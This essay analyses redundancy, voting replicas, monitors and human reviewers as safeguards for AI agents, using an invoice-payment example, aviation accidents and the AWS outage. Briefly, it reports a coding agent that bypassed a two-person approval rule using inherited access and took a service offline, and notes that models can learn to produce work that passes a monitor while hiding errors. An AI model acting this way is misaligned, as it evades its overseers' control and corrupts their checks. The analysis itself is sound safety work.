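If each replica is wrong 1% of the time, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Three wrong payments a month would get through instead of 100, and the loss would fall from 500,000 euros to about 15,000.

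The formula is slightly pessimistic, because two wrong replicas may name different accounts. In that case there is no majority, and the voter can put the payment on hold.

Voting only helps when each replica is right more than half the time. If each is wrong 50% of the time, the vote is as reliable as one replica, and if each is wrong 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 64.8% of the time. An agent with a 1% error rate overall could still be wrong about most well-made forgeries, and for those the vote would make a wrong payment more likely.

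### The floor under the vote

The voter is a component too, so premise 1 applies to it. For example, it might compare account numbers as text and treat the same number with and without spaces as two different accounts. If it then finds no majority and passes on the first proposal it received, the vote has achieved nothing. Let v be the probability that the voter fails in a way that sends a wrong payment. Then

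P(system wrong) = v + (1 − v) × P(vote wrong)

With v = 0.1%, the system is wrong 0.13% of the time. That is 13 payments a month, and the voter causes ten of them.

The replicas may also share an input. Suppose one program converts scanned invoices to text for all three agents, and its mistakes cause 20% of each agent's errors. When it misreads a digit in an account number, all three agents propose the same wrong account, so the voter receives a unanimous wrong result. This happens on 0.2% of payments. Each agent's other errors still occur independently, at a rate of about 0.8%, and by the voting formula they produce a wrong result on about 0.02% of payments. Together with the voter's 0.1%, the system is now wrong 0.32% of the time.

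Adding more replicas reduces only part of this total:

| Wrong payments a month | Three replicas | Five replicas | Unlimited replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, perfect voter | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Voter fails 0.1% of the time | 13.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Shared input also causes 20% of errors | 31.9 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

In a fault tree for three replicas and a voter, the minimal cut sets include the three pairs of replicas and two single-member sets, "the voter fails" and "the shared input is wrong". With five replicas, it takes three wrong agents to win the vote instead of two, but both single-member sets remain. The voter is a single point of failure that did not exist before the company added the replicas.

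The company could replicate the voter too, but something would then have to combine the voters' outputs, because the bank should receive only one instruction per invoice. It is more practical to keep the voter simple enough to test thoroughly. With the shared input included, three replicas and a voter are more reliable than a single agent as long as the voter fails on fewer than about 0.8% of payments.

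### Three models reading chemical hazard pages

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied the same formula to real language models. Their system returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for a chemical. One agent finds the agency's page for the chemical, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the statements from the images.

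They replicated only the third agent, using GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that a company could run on its own computers. Each model read saved pages for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, ten times each. Server errors removed three of the 270 calls. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the agency's list exactly. The voter kept each hazard statement that a majority of the models reported.

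No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The models differed greatly on the other seven, to which Tunctürk and colleagues gave 80% of the weight in the overall figures:

| Configuration | Failures on pages with several statements | Range for the overall failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 7 of 69 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
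| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 70 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote, predicted from the separate results | – | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Vote, measured | 1 of 70 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

The vote did much better than the two weaker models but no better than the best one, GPT-5-mini. Even if GPT-5-mini never fails, the vote can fail when both of the other models do, because they outvote it. At their observed failure rates of 10% and 43%, this should happen on about 4% of the harder pages. By the same arithmetic, the vote would be the better choice only if GPT-5-mini failed on more than about 8% of those pages.

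The invoice agent could have the same problem. If the company added two cheap agents that are each wrong 10% of the time, the system would send 118 wrong payments a month even with a perfect voter, compared with 100 from the original agent alone.

Tunctürk and colleagues also varied the two quantities they had to assume, the voter's failure rate and how much the models' failures share a cause. The predictions in the table use a voter failure rate of 0.1%. At 5%, the vote's range rises to 0.083–0.108, which leaves little advantage over Gemini alone. Varying the shared cause had much less effect, because the formula can attribute to it only as many failures as the best model has, and GPT-5-mini had almost none.

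#### The fallback that the model left out

The voted system failed only once, on acetone. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the voter kept only statements that both remaining models reported. One of them left out a statement, so the voter dropped it.

The hazard model had no branch for this fallback. Tunctürk and colleagues had deliberately made their approximation pessimistic by counting any two failed models as a failed vote, but when only two models are left, one failure is enough to fail the vote.

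The invoice system would need a fallback rule too. If one agent is down and the other two must agree, any single error produces a disagreement. If each agent makes errors on 1% of payments, about 2% of payments would be held until the third agent recovered. Holding a payment is fairly safe, but the same rule could be dangerous in a system where a disagreement causes a hazard statement to be dropped.

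#### How much the study can establish

The 267 calls are much weaker evidence than 267 different pages would be. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's 30 came from three. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267. When they counted substances instead of calls, the range became 0.004 to 0.335 for GPT-5-mini and 0.048 to 0.407 for the predicted vote. These ranges overlap too much to tell whether the vote is worse than the best model.

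The ranges also reflect only different assumptions about the models before testing. They don't include random sampling variation, so they are narrower than ordinary confidence intervals would be.

The study also provides little evidence about shared errors. Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run, though independent failures would have coincided in about three of the 70 runs. But Gemini failed on only one of the seven substances and Qwen on three, so chance alone would produce no overlap four times in seven.

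All the models received the same correct page. In use, the first agent might open the page for the wrong chemical. Three models could then read that page correctly and all agree on the wrong hazards.

### Two frozen sensors and one that worked

The Lion Air crash, in which MCAS relied on a single sensor, suggests that aircraft should compare several sensors. The Airbus A321 has three that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall, so an automatic protection lowers the nose when the measured angle passes a limit.

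On 5 November 2014, this protection put an A321 with 109 people on board into an unwanted descent over northern Spain. The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, includes Airbus's explanation. Eight minutes after take-off, two of the three sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees, a normal reading at the time. But the limit falls as the aircraft flies faster, and when it dropped to 4.2 degrees, the two frozen sensors falsely indicated an approaching stall.

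When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down and the aircraft began to lose 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled his control stick all the way back and levelled off about 4,000 feet lower.

The flight computers compare each sensor's reading with the average of all three and reject any sensor that differs by more than a set amount. If two sensors are stuck at the same value and the third is correct, the average is twice as far from the correct reading as from the stuck ones, so the computers will always reject the correct sensor first. On this flight they rejected it about a minute after the protection activated.

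The rejection came too late to have caused the descent. As long as the computers accept the first two sensors, they use only those two, so they were already ignoring the correct reading. But the voting misled the crew afterwards, because a fault message named the third sensor. When the crew switched off its data unit, nothing changed, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the stick for almost an hour. They then switched off the second unit as well, which left the computers with only one reading they accepted and disabled the protection. The aircraft landed safely.

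A similar fault had contributed to an accident six years earlier, when an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without properly covering its sensors, and water inside two of them froze during the flight. The crew then slowed down to check that the protection worked. It never activated, because the frozen sensors still indicated a normal cruising angle.

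Albright (2016) reproduces the findings of BEA, the French investigator. The monitoring system gave no warning because the two sensors had frozen at nearly the same time and angle. The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning, but the crew lost control. They had improvised the check at about 3,000 feet, far below the altitude in Airbus's manual, so the frozen sensors were only one of several causes.

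The same failure mode caused a missed hazard in 2008 and a wrongful intervention in 2014. In both cases water or ice disabled the sensors. An aircraft with only the first sensor would have had the same false reading, so the redundancy did not help, and in 2014 it also indicated the wrong part to the crew.

Engineers knew about this weakness before the Spanish incident. The European aviation regulator, EASA (2012), issued an emergency directive after an A330's sensors all froze during a climb, warning that two or three sensors could freeze at the same angle. A month after the 2014 incident, Airbus told A320-family crews to switch off two of the three data units if this fault occurred, because that was the quickest way to remove the false majority, even though it also removed most of the redundancy.

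### The AWS outage of October 2025

Replicas contributed more directly to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies. Programs find DynamoDB, one of AWS's databases, through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, and AWS updates the DynamoDB entries automatically. A program called the Planner writes plans that list which addresses to use, and another called the Enactor applies them. AWS runs three copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

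AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of these copies interfered with each other on 19 October 2025 in its Northern Virginia region:

1. The first Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
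3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own. At about the same time, the first Enactor finally applied its old plan to the region's main address, replacing the newer one. It relied on its earlier check, which was now out of date.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, although that plan was now in use. This removed every address from the region's main DynamoDB entry.

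The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the three copies of the Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. Customers could not connect normally for nearly three hours.

AWS had foreseen that two Enactors might try to update the same address at the same time, and it used database transactions to keep each update consistent. The fault arose from the order of several updates, each valid by itself. Testing one Enactor alone would not have revealed the fault, because a single copy can't overwrite another copy's newer plan. AWS could have found the hazard only by examining how the copies interacted, which is strong evidence for premise 3.

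Other services that depended on DynamoDB took much longer to recover, and the whole disruption lasted over 14 hours. One of AWS's monitors prolonged it. This monitor checks the equipment that distributes network traffic and takes faulty equipment out of service. That morning, AWS was putting new servers into use before their network settings had reached them, so healthy equipment kept failing the checks. The monitor removed it, restored it when the next check succeeded, and removed it again. Connection errors stopped after engineers switched off the automatic removal. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity the monitor can remove.

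The invoice system could develop a similar fault if the company used the replicas as standbys instead of voters. A second agent would take over whenever the first stopped responding. If the first were only slow, both might pay the same invoice. Someone analyzing a single agent would have no reason to include this hazard.

### How errors spread through groups of agents

Experiments on AI agents offer more controlled evidence about topology, but they are few and test only simple arrangements. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied chains in *OrchestraBench*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through a calculation in stages, each using earlier results. They planted one fault at the first stage and counted how many later stages had wrong results, over 750 runs.

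Faults in a tool did no lasting damage, because the agent noticed the failure and did the calculation by hand. The other four kinds of fault, such as false information in the agent's context or an ambiguous instruction, spread further in longer chains:

| Stages in the chain | Later stages with wrong results, on average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 3.63 |
| 7 | 4.67 |

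Much of this growth follows from the design, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In a chain of sums, a wrong number makes every later sum wrong unless someone corrects it, so an error can affect more sums in a longer chain. The figures show how much work an undetected error can invalidate, but not that errors occur more often in longer chains.

A retry is like a replica that runs after the original instead of alongside it. In a separate set of 150 runs, retrying did not help with the three faults that the agent never recovered from, because each new attempt started from the same corrupted information. When Chen and colleagues recast the calculation as a loan approval with four business roles, the agent still never recovered from these faults, and its recovery from tool faults fell from 100% to 70%.

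Chen and colleagues also tested routers, which decide how the system should handle each task. Everything passes through a router, as it does through a voter. One router that followed simple labels attached to the tasks was right on all 16 tasks with accurate labels and wrong on all ten with misleading or missing ones. A router that always made the same choice got two of those ten right. Claude, which read the task descriptions, was right on all 26. The ten difficult tasks were a deliberate worst case, so they don't show how often a rule-based router would fail in normal use.

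In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) compared groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents under three topologies: a visible leader, a hidden coordinator that edited the messages between agents, and no hierarchy. Each group reviewed a software specification containing three planted errors, including a serious security flaw. The groups found at least one of these errors in all 125 runs.

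Every group succeeded, so the task was too easy to show whether topology matters. A group needed to find only one of three errors. Fukui also scored the answers by keywords and did not trace how mistakes passed from one agent to another. In small pilot rounds with a weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, the share of groups that found an error fell from 89% to 62% and then to 11%. A harder task or a weaker model might therefore have revealed differences between the three topologies.

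Together, the two studies suggest that repeating the work doesn't remove an error that entered earlier, and that a company shouldn't assume results from one arrangement of agents carry over to another. Neither study measured how often a particular topology causes losses in practice.

### When redundancy helps

Defenders of redundancy can reply that these cases are exceptions and that replicas still make systems safer on balance. Much of the evidence supports them. Even with an imperfect voter and a shared input, the three invoice agents cut wrong payments from 100 a month to 32. In the hazard-page study, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although changes took longer to copy to and from Northern Virginia.

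The accidents also can't show that redundancy does more harm than good. AWS doesn't say how many outages its three Enactors had prevented before they caused one, and prevented outages don't get public reports. For the A321, BFU was still collecting data from airlines to estimate how often such incidents were likely to occur.

Replicas are most useful against failures that affect one component at a time and are easy to recognise, such as a crash. The invoice agent is down about 43 minutes a month. If an equally reliable, independent standby can take over at once, both are down together for less than three seconds a month. A crashed agent also can't outvote a working one. Wrong answers are harder to handle because the voter can recognise them only by comparing the replicas' answers. In that case, voting works best when the replicas are about equally good, receive separate inputs and are prone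 to error on different cases.

The right comparison for a group of replicas is the best single component the company could use instead, as Tunctürk and colleagues also recommend. For the invoice system, the original monitor is another alternative to compare. Under the simple voting formula, three agents lose 15,000 euros a month, far less than the 89,600 lost with one agent and a monitor. Including the voter and the shared input raises the three agents' loss to about 159,000 euros, which makes the monitor look better. But if this agent's errors are mostly on hard invoices, the total loss with the monitor could be about 210,000 euros, and the replicas would lose more too. The company can't tell which safeguard to buy until it has included the shared causes of failure in both estimates.

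The system could also send a payment to a person whenever the agents disagree. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest this for their own system but did not test it. The person would then decide disputed cases instead of the voter, but a unanimous wrong answer would still go through. The hazard model would also need to include the person and their probability of choosing the wrong account.

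## Reviewers with authority: conflicting decisions and changed behaviour

A person who settles disputes between invoice agents can do harm by choosing the wrong account, delaying a correct payment, deciding after the due date, or contradicting a colleague who has authority over the same payment. Other staff may also become less careful because they know someone is checking.

An analyst can put all of these events into a hazard model, but has to think of them first. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) provides a procedure for finding them.

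### STPA applied to an accountant

Suppose an accountant must approve every payment that the invoice agent proposes before it goes to the bank. Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The company wants to avoid paying the wrong account and leaving a supplier unpaid. The hazards are that an order to pay the wrong account has gone to the bank, and that a correct payment has not gone out when it is due.
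2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The accountant can approve or reject a payment. The information includes the invoice, the proposed payment and, later, the bank statement.
3. List the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that can lead to a hazard in a particular situation if someone gives, withholds or mistimes them.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why someone might act unsafely, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

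In the third step, the analyst considers four types of unsafe action for each command:

| Type of unsafe action | What the accountant might do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving a command | Withhold approval from a correct payment | The supplier goes unpaid |
| Giving a command | Approve a payment to the wrong account | The company loses 5,000 euros |
| Acting too early, too late or out of order | Approve a correct payment after its due date, or approve a new account number before the supplier confirms it | A late payment, or money in the wrong account |
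| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Compare the first 20 account numbers in a batch and approve the rest unread | Money in the wrong account |

The last type applies only to actions that take time. Approval is instantaneous, so here it describes the checking that should come before approval.

A miss rate and a wrongful block rate cover the first two rows but give little information about timing. An accountant who judged every payment correctly but took three weeks over each would score perfectly on both, and suppliers would still go unpaid.

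Leveson and Thomas also warn against omitting an unsafe action because another safeguard should catch it. The analyst must list "the accountant approves a payment to the wrong account" even if a monitor checks the payment afterwards, because STPA is meant to find the worst case, in which the monitor may not work.

The fourth step depends heavily on what each decision-maker believes. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, did not deploy because a soft touchdown in a crosswind had not activated the switches that detect weight on the wheels. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. Without the reversers, this accelerated the aircraft into a highway embankment.

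The accountant could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that the monitor has compared the account numbers when it has checked only the amounts. The accountant's decision would be reasonable given that belief, so the remedy is to show the accountant what the monitor checked.

A reviewer's correct judgment can also fail to take effect if an agent can act without asking for it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 incident involving Kiro, an Amazon coding agent. Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, and it bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It then took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

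### Two people in charge of one payment

Suppose the company gives its finance manager the same power to approve payments as the accountant, so that payments don't wait when one of them is away. If either can approve a payment, the manager may release one that the accountant has rejected. If both must approve, either can leave a supplier unpaid by withholding approval, and each may assume that the other has compared the account numbers.

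Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, distinguishes two arrangements in which such problems are likely. In an overlap area, two decision-makers control the same thing and can give conflicting commands. In a boundary area, their responsibilities meet, and each may leave a task to the other.

Her example of an overlap is an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway in Bangalore. One pilot had switched off his flight director, a guidance system, and assumed his colleague would do the same. The colleague didn't, and the resulting combination of settings contributed to the crash. Her example of a boundary is the loss of a Milstar satellite in a failed launch. Nobody had tested the rocket's software with the data it would actually use, because everyone assumed someone else was doing it.

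Giving one person authority over the other can prevent conflicting commands, but it creates delays and makes the system depend more on one person. Leveson and Thomas therefore don't recommend one arrangement for every system. For instance, if a company wants anyone who spots fraud to be able to stop it at once, it may prefer to let several people block payments independently.

### The collision over Überlingen

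On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near the German town of Überlingen after their crews received conflicting instructions. All 71 people on board died.

Both aircraft had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft. When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, their computers coordinate so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other a command to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, but he noticed the danger too late.

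BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) and FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, give the sequence in universal time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
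| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's captain followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when TCAS commanded them to climb, and they kept descending. Their copilot objected that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

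#### Why nobody resolved the conflict

The two crews had learned different rules. The Tupolev's operations manual gave priority to the controller's instructions and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator based its training on guidance that required pilots to follow TCAS, which BFU considered clear. International rules didn't resolve this difference, because they left pilots free to use their own judgment. According to FAA, investigators concluded that each crew had followed the procedures it was taught.

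The controller didn't know what TCAS had commanded, because the equipment did not send its commands to the ground. He depended on the crews to tell him. The Boeing's crew reported the command 23 seconds after receiving it, but both pilots spoke at once, and part of their message overlapped with a call from another aircraft. The controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend and believed he had resolved the danger, so he had turned back to a delayed Airbus on a second screen.

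TCAS can reverse its commands if a crew manoeuvres the wrong way, but only under strict conditions, which the BFU found were not met here. For example, the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers added these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots trust the system less, so they had taken some account of how pilots would react.

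The conflicting instructions had a common cause. TCAS issues commands when the usual separation between aircraft has broken down, and a controller who notices the breakdown late is likely to give an urgent instruction at about the same time. An analyst who treated the controller and TCAS as independent layers of protection would have missed this connection.

Conflicting instructions were one of several causes. Maintenance had disabled a visual warning on the controller's screen, and he didn't know it was unavailable. BFU calculated that the warning would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a warning but couldn't reach Zurich by telephone. The second controller on duty in Zurich was resting, a practice that managers had tolerated for years.

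#### One model can still miss the conflict

Before the Überlingen collision, engineers at MITRE, a US research organisation, had built a fault tree for TCAS with nearly 300 boxes, covering TCAS, the pilot and the ground controller. Leveson considered it the best fault tree she had seen for such a complex system, but she reports that it did not include the combination that caused the collision.

This complicates the general claim about safeguards, because analysts can miss a joint failure even when their model could represent it. MITRE's model included both the safeguard and the people around it, so it could have represented the conflict, but the analysts had not thought of it.

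Leveson argues that STPA is better at finding such conflicts because it makes the analyst examine places where two decision-makers control the same process. But she invented the underlying accident model and did her analysis after the collision, and she concedes that hindsight may have helped. The comparison supports searching for conflicting commands during hazard analysis, but it isn't a fair test of which method finds more hazards.

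BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller instructs them otherwise. This rule resolves the conflict if pilots follow it, but Leveson points out that it also adds an unsafe action to the list: a pilot failing to follow the rule. BFU also recommended work on sending TCAS commands to controllers automatically, so that controllers would know when a crew was no longer following their instructions.

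The company should decide in advance whether the accountant or the manager prevails when they disagree, and its payment system should show each of them the other's decision.

### A safety tool that analysed itself

The same method can be applied to software that checks other software. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses large language models to carry out STPA, then used STPA to analyse tools of this kind.

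They treated five parts of the process as decision-makers: the language model that writes the analysis, a validator that looks for errors, a voter that compares the results of different models, an export gate that controls whether the finished report can leave the tool, and an engineer who can override the gate. The commands included flagging an error, reporting a disagreement and distributing the report.

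The analysis found several problems, for which Tetteh and colleagues added countermeasures:

| Problem | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| The tool makes no record of a call to the language model | Log every call |
| Parts of one analysis come from different model versions | Record and fix the version |
| The model's governing instructions change between runs | Record a fingerprint of the instructions |
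| The voter reports total disagreement because models use different labels for the same things | Compare the content instead of the labels |
| Someone emails a report that still contains errors | Block export until the errors are resolved or an engineer gives a reason to override |
| A tampered system description steers the analysis | Treat descriptions from outside as untrusted |

Most of these are causes of hazards, as Leveson and Thomas use the word. The hazard would be that an engineer has a faulty safety analysis that appears sound, and relying on it could lead to a loss.

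The voter made a wrongful intervention by treating two models as disagreeing completely when they had found the same component but named it differently. The repaired voter compares words, and its match rate is still 43 to 61 percentage points below that of a method that compares meanings. The meaning-based method may count too many matches, so it is uncertain how many the voter misses. But an engineer who sees constant reports of disagreement may stop reading them.

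The export gate blocks the PDF and the email but always leaves a readable copy, because the engineer needs one to find and correct the errors that are blocking the export. The override creates a new unsafe action, since an engineer can give a poor reason for using it, but the tool records the reason.

Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design and checked whether it would identify their eight safety principles for the surrounding machinery. Two stronger models together found all eight, while a weaker pair found three. These scores come from a program that looks for particular wording. When an AI judge scored the same kind of material, its agreement with that program was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study shows that validators, voters and gates can be treated as decision-makers in an ordinary STPA, but wording matches are much weaker evidence that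 the countermeasures prevent losses.

### Approvals that go out of date

An approval that was correct when the accountant gave it can be wrong by the time the bank acts on it. Jarmak's rule that a pass for one version never counts for another prevents the agent from changing the account number after approval. But an unchanged payment can also become wrong. If the accountant approves a payment at nine and the supplier reports at noon that its account has been hacked, the bank should not send the payment at three.

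Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe a stricter system that the design company MewDesign uses for its coding agents. Each human approval works like a single-use ticket. It records who approved what, for which version and environment, and when. Before acting, the software checks that:

- the approver had the authority to approve this action
- the approval covers this particular task and version
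- nobody has used the approval before
- the approval has not expired, and no later event has made it invalid.

The single-use rule would also prevent the company's agent from paying the same invoice twice on one approval. The last condition would cover the hacked account, as long as someone had configured the software with the events that cancel an approval.

In one episode at MewDesign, a new version of some code arrived after a person had approved the previous one. The workflow cancelled the approval and blocked reuse of the old test results. Of five code changes that reached this stage in the study, three went on to a test release and two stopped. Pang and colleagues present this as early experience from one company, and they had no comparison group. They also acknowledge that the code could still change after the software checks the version but before it acts.

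The stricter rule makes more work for reviewers. If the agent revised half of its payments once after approval, the accountant would receive 15,000 requests a month instead of 10,000. A reviewer who must approve a payment again because the agent corrected a typo may start approving revisions without reading them, so it's worth having the agent finish its revisions before it requests approval.

### Reviewers who start from the author's account

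A reviewer can examine the right version and still repeat the author's mistake. Pang and colleagues warn that a reviewer who shares the author's premises and context may merely restate the author's conclusion. Telling an AI model to act as a critical reviewer gives it no new evidence, and even different models often make the same errors.

Suppose the agent proposes a payment to a new account and adds the note "supplier changed banks, see attached letter", but the letter is forged. An accountant who starts with the note will probably check the account number against the letter and find that it matches. An accountant who starts with the supplier record will see a different number and call the supplier. The second accountant may be no more careful than the first, but has a better chance of finding the fraud.

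MewDesign's reviewing agent reads the approved plan, the code changes and the test results itself instead of relying on a summary from the agent that wrote the code. This protects against a misleading summary but not against a mistake in the plan, because a reviewer who checks only whether the work follows the plan will approve work that follows a bad one.

Pang and colleagues also look for evidence from a system other than the one that performed the action. They learned to do this when a server accepted a request to install new software before the running software had changed. The acceptance showed only that the request had arrived, just as a bank's confirmation that it has received a payment order does not show that the money reached the right supplier.

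### People who check less because others check

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to add guards and patrols at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) questioned whether more guards would always make the plants safer and described three ways in which adding them could backfire.

The first, "common-mode error", is a common cause failure. Guards have access to sensitive places, so a single guard who helps an attacker can defeat several protections at once, and any added guard might do so. If each guard had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help an attacker, the chance of having at least one such guard would be about 1% with ten guards and about 5% with 50.

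If either the accountant or the manager can approve an invoice payment alone, adding a second approver gives a fraudster another person to recruit. But if both must approve, the fraudster has to recruit or deceive both.

Under "social shirking", people do less because they expect others to do the work. Suppose one accountant, working alone, catches 60% of the wrong payments. The company adds a second, and either can stop a payment. If each catches a share b of the wrong payments and their misses are independent, together they catch

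1 − (1 − b)²

The result depends on how much their effort falls:

| Share that each accountant catches | Share that the two catch together |
|---|---|
| 60% | 84% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 37% | 60% |
| 30% | 51% |

If each accountant checks a little less carefully, adding the second helps less. Assuming they miss payments independently, two accountants catch less than one only if each one's catch rate falls from 60% to below about 37%. A smaller fall would be enough if they tend to miss the same payments.

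The Zurich control room on the night of the Überlingen collision is a loose parallel. A system manager and a second specialist were there to support maintenance work, and the BFU thought that either could have helped the controller. Both assumed that helping was not their responsibility. Nobody had assigned them to watch the traffic, and the controller didn't know why they were there, so their presence added little protection.

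The third effect, "overcompensation", occurs when people take more risks because they feel protected. A company that sees its monitor stopping 90 wrong payments a month might let the agent handle unfamiliar suppliers or skip the usual checks on new accounts. Its error rate would then rise.

About 9.3% of payments would have to be wrong to cancel this monitor's benefit and return the company to its original loss of 500,000 euros a month, assuming the monitor's own error rates stay the same. If the share of wrong payments doubled to 2%, the monthly loss would rise from 89,600 to 139,200 euros, which is a serious increase but leaves most of the benefit intact.

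#### Evidence for Sagan's argument

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The simulation supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error could make additional guards counterproductive, and shirking strengthened this effect and made the system less efficient. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire.

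A simulation can test whether Sagan's conclusions follow from particular assumptions about guards, but not whether real guards behave that way. The model did not confirm overcompensation, but a different assumption about how strongly people respond to feeling safe could change that result.

In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn adds his own arguments, including that guards may stop believing they are valued members of a team. He cites interviews with guards and other sources as some evidence that the effects he describes occurred at US commercial nuclear plants after regulators ordered more security. This evidence concerns Bunn's additions, so it doesn't test Sagan's three effects. Although interviews can reveal low morale, they can't establish whether the plants became less secure overall. Bunn also stresses, as Sagan does, that the arguments don't rule out a substantial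 benefit from more guards but are reasons to think carefully about the number.

### Trusting the machine too much

When the other checker is a machine, psychologists call excessive trust in it automation bias. A person with this bias accepts an automated recommendation without the scrutiny they were there to provide. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found this pattern. They also cite the argument that the better a system performs, the less prepared people are to take over when it fails.

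The invoice example illustrates one possible reason. Without a monitor, an accountant who reviews the agent's payments finds one wrong payment in every 100. If a monitor checks first, it passes on 9,702 correct payments and ten wrong ones each month. The accountant would then find at most one wrong payment in every 971, and might reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

Even so, the ten that remain are worth 50,000 euros a month. If the accountant still caught 60% of them, the review would save 30,000 euros. If that share fell to 20%, it would save only 10,000, which may be less than the accountant's salary. In that case, an estimate based on the accountant's catch rate before the monitor was added would overstate the value of keeping both.

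In their collection of 695 incidents with AI agents and chatbots, Wang and colleagues found cases in which people stopped supervising a system while it was still working well. They also found failures that an approval step would have missed. But their sources record only incidents that caused harm or controversy, not occasions when a supervisor stayed alert and nothing happened, so the collection can't show how common the problem is or how much an AI system increases it.

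Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, so human approval can be a weak safeguard. This is weaker evidence of automation bias, because some testers may have been unable to recognise the danger even if they looked carefully.

To measure the bias directly, the company could add wrong payments to the accountant's queue, block them from reaching the bank, and compare the share the accountant catches in weeks with and without the monitor. If the shares were the same, the company could use one catch rate in both cases. However, accountants who know that some payments are traps may check more carefully than usual.

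AI models can also adapt to a checker. A model trained on a monitor's verdicts may learn to produce work that passes the monitor, including work with errors the monitor cannot detect.

### Can an analyst model such behaviour?

Critics can fairly object that people are too unpredictable to include in a hazard model. An accountant's attention varies with workload, mood and recent events, whereas a worn valve may fail at a steady rate. Any probability the analyst assigns may be little more than a guess, and using it in a formula could make it look more reliable than it is.

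Leveson and Thomas accept much of this. They argue that people and software don't fail randomly in the way fault tree probabilities require, and they see this as a reason to use a method that doesn't need probabilities. An STPA can include "the accountant approves the rest of the batch unread" as an unsafe action without estimating how often it happens.

Leveson describes two ways to analyse human behaviour. The analyst can start from the official procedure and ask specialists how people are likely to depart from it. Or the analyst can start from the hazard, work out which departures would cause it, and change the design to make those departures harder or less dangerous. The second approach doesn't require predicting what a particular person will do.

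An analyst can also often find what caused a change in behaviour. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Stronger pedals would have addressed only the breakage, whereas better software would give pilots the missing cue.

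MITRE's TCAS fault tree ended some branches with a note that the fault depended on human factors, so the analysts had not developed it further. At those points, a designer most needed to know what information the pilot would have and what might make it misleading.

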